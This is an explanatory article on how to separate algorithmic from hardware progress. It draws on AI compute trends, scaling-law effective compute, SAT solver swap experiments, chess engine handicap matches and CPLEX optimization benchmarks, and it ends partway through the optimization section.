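# Algorithmic progress versus hardware progress: how much of past performance gains came from better software

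## What counts as hardware and software progress

Computers do more today than they did ten or fifty years ago partly because of hardware progress and algorithmic progress. Hardware progress means that better machines do more computation per second, per dollar or per joule, whatever program they run. Algorithmic progress means that better methods need less computation for the same result. Computer scientists and economists have tried to work out how much each contributed to past gains in optimization, chess, artificial intelligence and other fields. They are interested partly in the history and partly in what happens to computing if either kind of progress slows down.

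Past performance gains came from faster computers, better programs, and people buying many more machines and running them for longer. To sort a list of a million names, insertion sort, which slides each name in turn into its place among the names already in order, needs about 250 billion comparisons on average. Merge sort, which orders small pieces of the list and then merges them into larger ones, needs about 20 million. On a machine that makes 100 million comparisons a second, insertion sort takes about 42 minutes and merge sort a fifth of a second. A machine a hundred times faster would cut insertion sort's time to 25 seconds. Someone with a hundred such lists could also buy a hundred of the old machines and sort all the lists in 42 minutes, which would take more money but no progress in machines or methods.

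Performance in this example is the time a computer takes to finish a fixed task. It can also be the quality of the result on a fixed budget, which is the more natural measure for AI. AI systems mostly do arithmetic, so researchers measure their computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A model learns by adjusting many internal numbers as it works through examples, and the total FLOP this takes is its training compute. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, which takes additional computation.

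Software progress is any reduction in the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and concedes that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for the two together, is probably a misnomer.

### Yardsticks for machines

The best-known statement about hardware is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not directly measure how fast a program runs. Engineers long measured that with SPECint, a suite of ordinary programs that work mainly with whole numbers, by comparing the programs' running times with those on a reference machine. AI researchers mostly use FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which a chip can do arithmetic. Buyers care about FLOP/s per dollar, which Our World in Data's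 *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines as the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a GPU. GPUs are chips that perform many calculations at once, and developers train most large models on them.

These measures can give very different results for the same chips. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Since it also costs six times as much, each H100 performs roughly a hundred times as much computation as a P100. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors would rise eightfold over the same six years.

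Number formats explain part of the gap. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4, and halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The gain can be larger if the chip has special circuits for the shorter format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that such circuits made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A chip's FLOP/s can therefore rise without the chip handling any more information. To correct for this, some analysts multiply the operations per second by the number of bits in each, and count bit-operations instead. If a chip can perform 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 200 trillion 8-bit ones, switching from 16 bits to 8 doubles its FLOP/s but leaves its bit-operations at 1,600 trillion a second.

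Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange them with other chips. In Epoch AI's older data, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. Memory and communication matter a good deal for inference, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) built an index that includes them as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Anyone who measured hardware progress only in FLOP/s over that year would have missed a large part of it and might have credited that part to software.

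### Chips, money and time

Training compute has grown much faster than any of these measures. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

Better chips account for less than half of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI analyzed 63 models released from 2018 on, each among the ten largest at its release, and fitted separate trends to chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Chip speed rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of runs 1.53×. Training compute is the product of the three, so their shares of its growth are calculated from logarithms: roughly a quarter from chip speed, two fifths from the number of chips and a third from longer runs.

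Speed per chip still flatters the hardware, since faster chips cost more. A split in terms of money starts from an identity:

training compute = (FLOP/s per dollar of chips) × (dollars of chips) × (seconds of training)

Epoch AI has two current estimates of growth in computation per dollar. Its overview of AI chips estimates a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 1.32× a year. For chips bought between 2023 and 2025, it finds faster growth of 1.49× a year, nearly all of it after mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate spending. Epoch AI also estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. The rest of the fivefold growth must come from spending on chips.

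| Yearly growth (share of total) | With the 2023–2025 chip trend | With the trend since the early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.49× (25%) | 1.32× (17%) |
| Spending on chips | 2.4× (54%) | 2.7× (62%) |
| Length of runs | 1.4× (21%) | 1.4× (21%) |
| Training compute | 5× | 5× |

This arithmetic is rough because the estimates cover different years, the 1.49× counts bit-operations and so excludes gains from shorter number formats, and any error in the other rows carries over into the spending row. The spending figure is probably too high. The table implies that the computing power of the clusters behind the largest runs grew about 3.6× a year, whereas Epoch AI finds 2.5× a year for the leading AI supercomputers since 2019. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive training run, which reflects both the chips and how long they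 are in use, has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly 2× a year. The table implies 3.4× or more. But even if clusters grew at 2.5× a year, spending would have to rise by 1.7× to 1.9× a year, which is still more than the chips improved.

Company figures also suggest that computing power has grown mostly through more hardware rather than more efficient hardware. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 4× a year, so more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 1.3. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI, though those totals include inference and experiments as well as large training runs.

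A study of "algorithms against compute" therefore compares algorithms with more than hardware. In a 2024 study of language models by Epoch AI researchers, most of the growth in compute came from higher spending and longer training. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, it supplies 41% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms, when compared with 5× growth in compute, but 73% when compared with chips that improve by 1.49× per dollar. Both figures describe the same industry in the same year, and other ways of calculating the shares would give different results.

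### Scaling laws and effective compute

To say that a method "cuts the compute threefold", researchers need to know how results depend on compute in the first place. They usually measure a language model's error by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. (Other scaling laws use the size of the model or the amount of data in place of compute.) A common form is

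L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and E the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit a and b to a series of training runs. On a graph with compute along the bottom and the avoidable loss, L − E, up the side, both on logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line sloping gently down to the right. If b is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss.

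If a better method lowers a by 10% and leaves E and b unchanged, the new line runs parallel to the old one and slightly below it. The vertical gap is a 10% reduction in avoidable loss at any given compute. The horizontal gap is much larger because the lines are so flat that the old method needs far more compute to reach the same loss. It needs (1/0.9)^(1/b) times as much, which is about 2.9 times for b = 0.1. A run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method then matches a run of about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP with the old one.

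That factor of 2.9 is the compute-equivalent gain, which Epoch AI calls the compute efficiency gain. The older method is the reference algorithm. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, which here comes to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if the reference algorithm is named, because the same training run has a different effective compute relative to a 2012 method than to a 2020 one.

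The gain is a single number only if the lines are parallel, and they may not be. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Effective compute is also a poor measure of the gains from distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a level of ability that has already been achieved. But a real gain in effective compute should also let a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP get more ability out of another run of that size, and distillation does not allow this.

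### Where software and hardware overlap

All of this assumes that an analyst can separate software improvements from hardware improvements, but the division is often a matter of convention. To benefit from shorter number formats, for example, AI developers had to learn how to train models with less precise numbers without degrading the results, and chip designers had to build circuits that process those numbers quickly. Neither step is worth much without the other, yet an analyst who measures hardware progress in FLOP/s attributes the whole gain to hardware.

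Chip designers now plan for this kind of dependence. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are built almost entirely for machine learning, and *1.3 Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* describes how their makers design the silicon, the links between chips and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) together, around the calculations that large models need. Hardware also affects which models work well. In training, a Transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits a GPU's thousands of parallel circuits, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Part of the Transformer's practical advantage therefore comes from how well it suits the GPU, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

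Some gains fit neither definition. MLPerf Inference is a set of speed tests for trained models, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the September 2026 round, Nvidia's software optimizations alone had raised its results by up to 1.6× since the previous round, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). For comparison, Nvidia's new VR200 chip beat the GB300 by 95%. Where better code performs the same arithmetic but keeps the chip busier, it raises utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves. The FLOP needed for an answer do not change, so this is not software progress as AI researchers measure it, although engineers would call it a software improvement. It is not hardware progress either, because the machine is the same. For training, Epoch AI found utilization rising by about 1.1× a year, based on only 22 models, and left it out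 of its split between hardware and software progress.

Older measures also mix hardware and software progress. A SPECint score depends on the compiler as well as the processor, so a better compiler can raise the score of an unchanged machine. An old program may also run much slower than a new machine allows, because it predates the machine's new circuits.

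## Swapping old and new programs and machines

The most direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to change one while keeping the other fixed. A swap experiment does this by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. Testers also run each program on a machine from its own period, so they can measure the gains from better software alone, a better machine alone, and both together. Few people have managed this, because programs from the 1990s seldom run on modern computers without substantial repair. The best attempts come from logic solving and chess.

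### The SAT time leap challenge

The propositional satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. For example, "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" all hold if A and C are true and B is false. Three variables have only eight combinations of true and false, but 200 variables have about 10^60, and engineers who check chip designs work on problems with far more variables.

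Programs called SAT solvers search these combinations. The classic method guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning. The solver traces each contradiction to the guesses that caused it and adds a condition forbidding that combination, so it doesn't repeat the same failure elsewhere in the search.

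In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer (a Pentium III at 467 MHz) with solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer (a Xeon at up to 3 GHz). SAT suits this comparison because the field has used one file format since 1993, so a solver from 1996 can read the same problems as one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues also ran every solver on the computer from its own period.

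| Solver | Instances solved on the 1999 machine | Instances solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| Maple (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 instances on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. But the two teams tied at 124 when counting every instance solved by at least one member of the team. Fichte and colleagues concluded that the teams performed similarly, with the new solvers slightly ahead, and that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The new solvers on the new machine averaged 191, far more than either team.

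### Dividing the credit

Fichte and colleagues compared the teams but did not divide the whole improvement between software and hardware. Their counts are enough to do so, and the calculation shows why such shares need careful reading.

Grasp solved 73 instances on the old machine, and Glucose solved 188 on the new one, an improvement of 115. Changing only the solver adds 33 instances (from 73 to 106), and changing only the machine adds 3 (from 73 to 76). The other 79 appear only when both change. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction term.

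The shares depend on who gets the 79. Suppose the new machine arrives first. Hardware then gets credit for 3 instances and software for the remaining 112, or 97% of the total. If the new solver arrives first, software gets 33 instances, or 29%, and hardware gets 82. History doesn't settle the order, since solvers and machines improved side by side. The Shapley decomposition, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, takes the average over all possible orders. Here there are only two:

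software = ½ × (33 + 112) = 72.5 instances

hardware = ½ × (3 + 82) = 42.5 instances

Software therefore gets 63% of the improvement. With two causes, the rule amounts to splitting the interaction term equally, which is a reasonable convention but not something anyone has measured. (Some studies of AI models use the same rule.)

For siege and Maple, the same calculation shows that hardware contributed more than software. Siege on the old machine solved 37 instances and Maple on the new one solved 195, an improvement of 158. The new solver alone adds 40, the new machine alone adds 56, and the interaction term is 62. Splitting the interaction term equally gives software 71 instances (45%) and hardware 87.

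Software's Shapley share exceeds half exactly when the new solver on the old machine beats the old solver on the new machine. Glucose beat Grasp in that comparison by 106 to 76, but Maple lost to siege by 77 to 93, which explains the reversal. Siege gained far more from the new machine than the other old solvers did, and Maple did worse on the old machine than the other new solvers. Of the nine possible pairings of an old solver with a new one, only siege with Maple gives hardware the larger share.

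| Old and new solvers compared | Old solver, old machine | New solver, old machine | Old solver, new machine | New solver, new machine | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and Glucose | 73 | 106 | 76 | 188 | 63% |
| siege and Maple | 37 | 77 | 93 | 195 | 45% |
| Average of each team | 53 | 94 | 80 | 191 | 55% |
| Solved by any team member | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 50% |
| satz and Glucose | 7 | 106 | 9 | 188 | 77% |

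Fichte and colleagues also tested satz, a 1998 solver without clause learning, but left it out of the contest. All six contestants have clause learning, so the contest does not measure the gains from its invention. With satz as the reference algorithm, software's share rises to 77%, so the choice of old program affects the estimate at least as much as changes in hardware do.

The interaction term also depends on the scale. Siege and Maple have an interaction of 62 when counted in instances but almost none when counted in ratios, because Maple solves 2.1 times as many instances as siege on either machine, and the new machine solves 2.5 times as many as the old one with either solver. The shares barely change in this case (software gets 44%), but a large interaction term does not prove that software and hardware depended on each other in any deep way. Grasp and Glucose show an interaction on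 both scales. Glucose solves 1.5 times as many instances as Grasp on the old machine and 2.5 times as many on the new one.

### Instances solved are not speed

Grasp solved only three more instances on a computer twenty years newer, though the Xeon's clock alone is six times as fast as the Pentium's. SAT instances vary enormously in difficulty, so one that Grasp can't finish in 15 minutes on the old machine may well need months, in which case a machine a hundred times faster won't finish it in 15 minutes either. An instance that used to take ten minutes and now takes ten seconds adds nothing to the count. The 37% attributed to hardware in the comparison of Grasp and Glucose is therefore a share of the extra instances solved, and nobody can convert it into a speedup without knowing how long the unsolved instances would have taken.

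Other features of the contest also affect the counts. There were only 200 instances, and Maple solved 195 of them on the new machine, so the contest could show almost no further progress. Fichte and colleagues used only solvers that run on a single processor core, and they limited every run to 512 MB of memory, about what a good computer had in 2002, although the Xeon machine had 128 GB. Raising the limit to 1 GB made very little difference to the solvers they checked, but the contest still did not measure any benefit from the new machine's extra cores, and measured hardly any from its extra memory.

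Maple's poor result on the old machine raises a different problem, which is that a newer program can evidently do better than an older one on new hardware but worse on old hardware. Maple came from the family of solvers that won the 2019 competition, yet on the 1999 machine it solved 77 instances, while MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 84. On the 2019 machine, Maple solved 195 and MiniSat 178. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that Maple's data structures and its tuning toward modern hardware contributed.

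### Chess engines with a handicap

Chess lets testers measure software progress as a speedup. They can give an old chess program, or engine, more time than a new one until the two are evenly matched. The ratio of their times is the compute-equivalent gain. Chess also has a common scale of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in a long match, and one rated 400 points above, about 91%.

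In most early tests the new engine kept winning, so the match was never even. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran one such test after hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, argue that engines had improved in the past ten years only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8, a new engine, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a desktop computer about fifty times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two, performing about 280 rating points better than Shredder despite the slower hardware. Six games is a very small sample (Silver had to enter every move by hand), and readers objected that a 2006 program could not make full use of a 2014 processor.

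Don Dailey (2010), in *harware vs software advances*, played RobboLito, one of the strongest engines of the time, against Genius 3 from 1994 on the same computer. Genius lost both games with 500 times as much thinking time. Dailey then raised the odds to 1000 to 1, giving RobboLito 30 seconds for 100 moves and Genius more than eight hours. His best guess was that computers had become about 500 times faster since 1994, so he was ready to say that software had advanced on the same general scale as hardware, although he had only a handful of games to go on. *The future of computer chess* (2025) discusses a later test between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish, a leading engine that did not yet use a neural network. Fruit lost heavily despite having 1000 times as much time.

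In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess engine would play on older, slower computers. He simulated them by limiting the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, and used old speed tests to work out which year's computers could have examined that many. He rated the limited engine by playing thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older engines. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 at full speed and 2850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In 1997, IBM had needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, to beat Kasparov. Hippke estimated that the gain from modern algorithms was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude more compute.

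| Older engine | Newer engine | Handicap on the newer engine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 3 (1994) | RobboLito (about 2010) | 1/500 of the time | Newer engine won both games |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (2020) | 1/1000 of the time | Newer engine won easily |
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | Machine 1/50 as fast | Newer engine won 5–1 |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 1/32 of the compute | Even match |

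The last row comes from a later experiment by Hippke and is the only one that gives the compute needed for parity instead of a lower limit. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute of Stockfish 13 to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, consumer processors priced under $1,000 became about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software accounts for 63% of the doublings.

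Hippke attributed less of the progress to software, concluding that compute explains 30–50% of it. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the compute, and Hippke compared this with the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a rating list with many engines and 631 when Stockfish plays only against itself. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they contain only software progress. Adding the 189 points from faster machines to the 379 gives a total of 568, of which hardware supplied a third. All the games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that the result would hold in longer ones.

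Robert Hyatt, the programmer of the chess engine Crafty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 1995 to 2010. VandeWettering (2014) explains in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* that Hyatt ran the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same hardware and found the new one 360 points stronger. Computers had become about 1000 times faster, or ten doublings in speed, and Hyatt's tests suggested that each doubling added about 80 points to Crafty's rating. Hardware therefore contributed about 800 points, and software less than a third of the total gain. Hyatt did not trust the totals but thought the ratio would hold up.

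One objection in the forum thread *Final results* is that a single program's history may not represent computer chess as a whole. If Crafty was near the top in 1995 and well behind the best engines in 2010, its 360 points understate the progress programmers had made overall. The hardware speedup of 1000 was also disputed. In *harware vs software advances*, Hyatt based it on the number of positions Crafty examined per second, about 30,000 on a 1995 Pentium and close to 30 million on a computer with eight cores. Dailey got a factor of about 100 using Rebel, an old program that nobody had adapted to new machines and that could use only one core. With Dailey's figure and 80 points per doubling, hardware's contribution falls from 800 points to about 530, and software's share rises from 31% to 40%. Much of the disagreement was about who gets the credit when programmers rewrite an engine to suit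 a new chip. Hyatt credited the hardware, while Dailey thought much of the gain was the programmers' work.

### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure this disagreement. He distinguished three reasons why computers play better chess: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers test and tune an engine on the machines they expect it to run on. A modern engine is therefore suited to a much larger search than any 1995 computer could carry out, and it loses part of its advantage when it is limited to a small one.

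Christiano wanted two matches between an old engine and a new one:

1. The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How little compute does the new engine need to beat it?
2. The new engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How much compute does the old engine need to beat it?

In symbols, let C_old(R) and C_new(R) be the compute that each engine needs to play at rating R. The gain from software at that rating is

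G(R) = C_old(R) / C_new(R)

The first match measures G at the old engine's level and the second at the new engine's level. If G were the same at every level, one match would be enough. Christiano expected it to differ. In his made-up example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware in one match, a 100-fold software gain, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the other, a 10,000-fold gain. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is also scale-dependent.

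He took the first result to measure only how much software had improved at the job the old engine was built for. That figure is probably somewhat too low, since few people still work on making engines play well on tiny computers. The second result also includes gains from adapting software to bigger computers. Most published estimates of software progress fall between the two, depending on the hardware used in the tests. Christiano wanted to forecast how fast software would improve if research effort grew enormously. The difference matters for that forecast because gains from adaptation may not continue unless computers keep growing.

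He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment and suggested Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, as the old engine. Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8 give a rough answer for the first match. With that engine, an entrant could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning with the old software by much more than a factor of 1000. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for at most 36% of the combined gain at the 1995 level of play.

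The second match has no complete result. Fritz had no interface that modern testing programs could use until 2001, so Hippke replaced it with Rebel 6, an engine from a family that had won the 1992 championship. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer, which shows only that the gap is too large to measure that way. Hippke would have had to give Rebel far more compute to find the point of parity, and he was on holiday without access to a good computer. The 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and 13 is a partial substitute, but it covers eight years rather than twenty-five.

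The evidence still supports Christiano's suspicion that the gain depends on scale. In Hippke's 2020 experiment, Stockfish 8's advantage over engines of the time shrank on the slowest machines, from the 386 era, where "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have". Fruit lost at odds of 1000 to 1 in its favor, even though it was ten years newer than the Fritz that would have roughly matched its opponent at 50 to 1. Fruit probably had far more compute than any 1995 machine could offer, so its loss would fit a gain that grows with compute, but it also faced a later Stockfish under different conditions.

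The benefit of neural networks depends especially heavily on hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, can outplay classical engines on modern hardware with graphics processors. But Hippke found that at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, it reached a rating of about 3000, a level Stockfish 8 reached with about half the compute. The networks that improved chess engines after 2017 would therefore have made them weaker in 1996. On a still older machine, the larger networks would not run at all.

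A doubling of compute adds fewer rating points on a fast machine than on a slow one. Hippke estimates, in the replies to Christiano, that it adds about 300 points on a very slow machine, 70 in the range where engines usually play, and 30 after about ten doublings. Dividing rating points between hardware and software therefore gives hardware a larger share on slow machines than on fast ones, even if the machines improve at the same pace. The same problem affects studies that fit regressions to decades of chess ratings.

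### Lost programs, small memories and the choice of test

Swap experiments are good at settling whether software progress is real. If a new program beats an old one on the old machine, or with a fiftieth of the time, a faster processor cannot explain the result, and the conclusion does not depend on a fitted model. Swap experiments are much less useful for estimating software's share of the gains across a whole field, partly for practical reasons.

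Much of the old software has disappeared. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and Fichte and colleagues could run it only because an old compiled copy still worked. They had to leave out BerkMin, a leading solver of the early 2000s, because it survived as a compiled program that no modern system would run. They also could not install a 1999 operating system on the 2019 computer, and used modern operating systems throughout, with modern compilers wherever they had source code. Most of the old solvers therefore benefited from twenty years of better compilers, which the contest does not count as software progress.

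Repairs can also change what the testers measure. For *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) collected solvers dating back to 1992 and wrote nearly 9,800 lines of patches. Some of the old programs silently cut off any condition longer than a fixed limit, so they solved a different problem from the one in the file. Repairs make the comparison fairer, but a repaired solver is no longer quite the program that people had in the 1990s.

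The choice of instances may matter even more. Fichte and colleagues needed problems that old solvers had some chance of solving but that were not trivial for new ones. Glucose solved nearly all of a well-known set from the early 1990s in under a second each, while many recent competition problems were too big for the old machine. They chose a set from the 2009 and 2012 competitions, which fell between the two generations. Biere and colleagues ran a slightly later version of Grasp and the 2016 version of Glucose on the 400 instances of the 2022 competition, using the same modern hardware for both. Grasp solved 7 and Glucose 208, a ratio of about 30 to 1. On the set that Fichte and colleagues chose, the ratio on modern hardware was 2.5 to 1. The ranking of recent solvers also depends on the instances. The 2021 winner beat the 2023 winner by 284 to 272 on the 2022 instances but lost by 223 to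 285 on the 2023 instances. Competitors submit many of the problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that some teams in 2023 submitted ones that suited their own techniques.

Memory limits which swaps are possible. The dedicated chess computers of the 1980s and early 1990s often had an 8-bit processor running at about 5 MHz, up to 64 KB of permanent memory for the program and 8 KB of working memory. The best of them were rated about 1950. In *The future of computer chess*, some programmers argued that if software had really improved, a modern engine should beat those machines on their own hardware. Stockfish does not fit into 64 KB, so nobody can run the match without removing most of what makes it strong. The problem is smaller for ordinary computers. Hippke found that the size of an engine's working memory changed its rating by only a few points, and one participant in the thread pointed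 out that a home computer of 2005 had more than enough memory for the Stockfish that beat Fruit. Christiano still wanted to limit the new engine to the old machine's memory and to exclude stored tables of solved endgames, which now take up as much as 140 terabytes and add perhaps 50 points to an engine's rating.

Part of a new program's advantage can come from the faster hardware used to develop it, even when the program runs on an old machine. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having versions of the engine play large numbers of fast games against each other, and they keep the changes that win. Computers in 1995 were too slow to play that many games in a practical amount of time. When the tuned engine later beats Fritz at the speed of a 1995 computer, the whole gain counts as software progress, even though the developers needed modern machines to achieve it.

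## Running successive software versions on one machine

A simpler test than a swap experiment is to run successive versions of a program on one computer. Because the hardware never changes, any difference in speed must come from the software. Running one unchanged program on an old and a new machine then measures the hardware gain separately. The longest records of this kind cover optimization solvers, which companies use to plan production, deliveries and staff schedules. Vendors have sold them in numbered versions since the 1980s, and some of the old versions still run.

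### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets. A table takes 6 hours of labor and 1 sheet of wood and earns $50. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns $40. The workshop has 24 hours of labor and 6 sheets of wood. If it makes x tables and y cabinets, its problem is to

maximize 50x + 40y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y at least zero.

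This is a linear program, because the goal and the limits involve only sums of fixed multiples of the variables. The best answer is 3 tables and 1½ cabinets, which earn $210. If nobody will buy half a cabinet, x and y must be whole numbers, and the problem becomes an integer program (or a mixed-integer program, if only some of the variables must be whole). Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet gives $190, but 4 tables and no cabinets earn $200.

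Solvers find such answers by branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets 1½ cabinets, so it splits the problem in two. With 2 or more cabinets, the workshop can earn at most $180. With 1 or none, the best plan is 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, so the solver splits again, into plans with at most 3 tables ($190) and plans with at least 4 ($200). No remaining plan can beat $200, so the search ends after five linear programs, or nodes. A hard industrial model can take millions. Better software can solve each node faster or use fewer nodes, for example by adding cutting planes, which are extra limits that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

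### The 82-year calculation

The best-known claim about software progress appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US President by his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, had told the council about a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

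The figure of 43,000 comes from a test that Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, describes in the slides for *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017). The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and every run used a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. CPLEX 1.0, from 1988, took 29.8 days. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as CPLEX 1.0.

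The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by roughly 1,000. Nobody ran the model on a 1988 computer, which probably couldn't have loaded it. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) recall in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that the largest linear program Bixby's 512 MB machine could handle in 1999 had 1.7 million variables.

Grötschel's production-planning model was also an unusually favorable case. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports average gains for linear programs between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The production-planning model gained thirteen times as much from software as that average. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 61% of the improvement using the council's figures and 52% using Bixby's averages.

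Earlier comparisons of CPLEX versions, collected by Koch and colleagues, show that large and difficult models usually gain the most. The averages are geometric means, so a few enormous speedups don't dominate them.

| CPLEX versions | Models | Average speedup | Speedup on difficult models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2001 | 677 linear | 2.3× | Over 20× (more than 500,000 constraints) |
| 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 integer | 12× | 528× (old version needed over 27 hours) |
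| 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 integer | 4.7× | Up to 79× (difficult for the old version) |

Part of this pattern may be an artifact of how the models were selected. Reordering a problem's constraints can greatly change a solver's running time without changing the problem mathematically. Selecting models on which the old version was slow therefore also selects its unlucky runs, and a new version would beat those even if it were no better on average.

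### Bixby's version-by-version product

The council also cited a 30,000-fold gain for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. This matches a test Bixby ran in late 2007. He took twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11 (2007), and ran each on 1,892 real-world models, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the one before it on the models that at least one of the two had solved, counting an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven gains gives a factor of more than 29,000. The largest single gain, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers implemented some thirty years of published theory that had mostly gone unused in commercial solvers.

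Comparing the first and last versions directly gives a far smaller speedup. According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11 and found an average 68-fold speedup. Lodi seems to have used results from the same test, since his time limit and count of 1,852 models match those in Bixby's slides.

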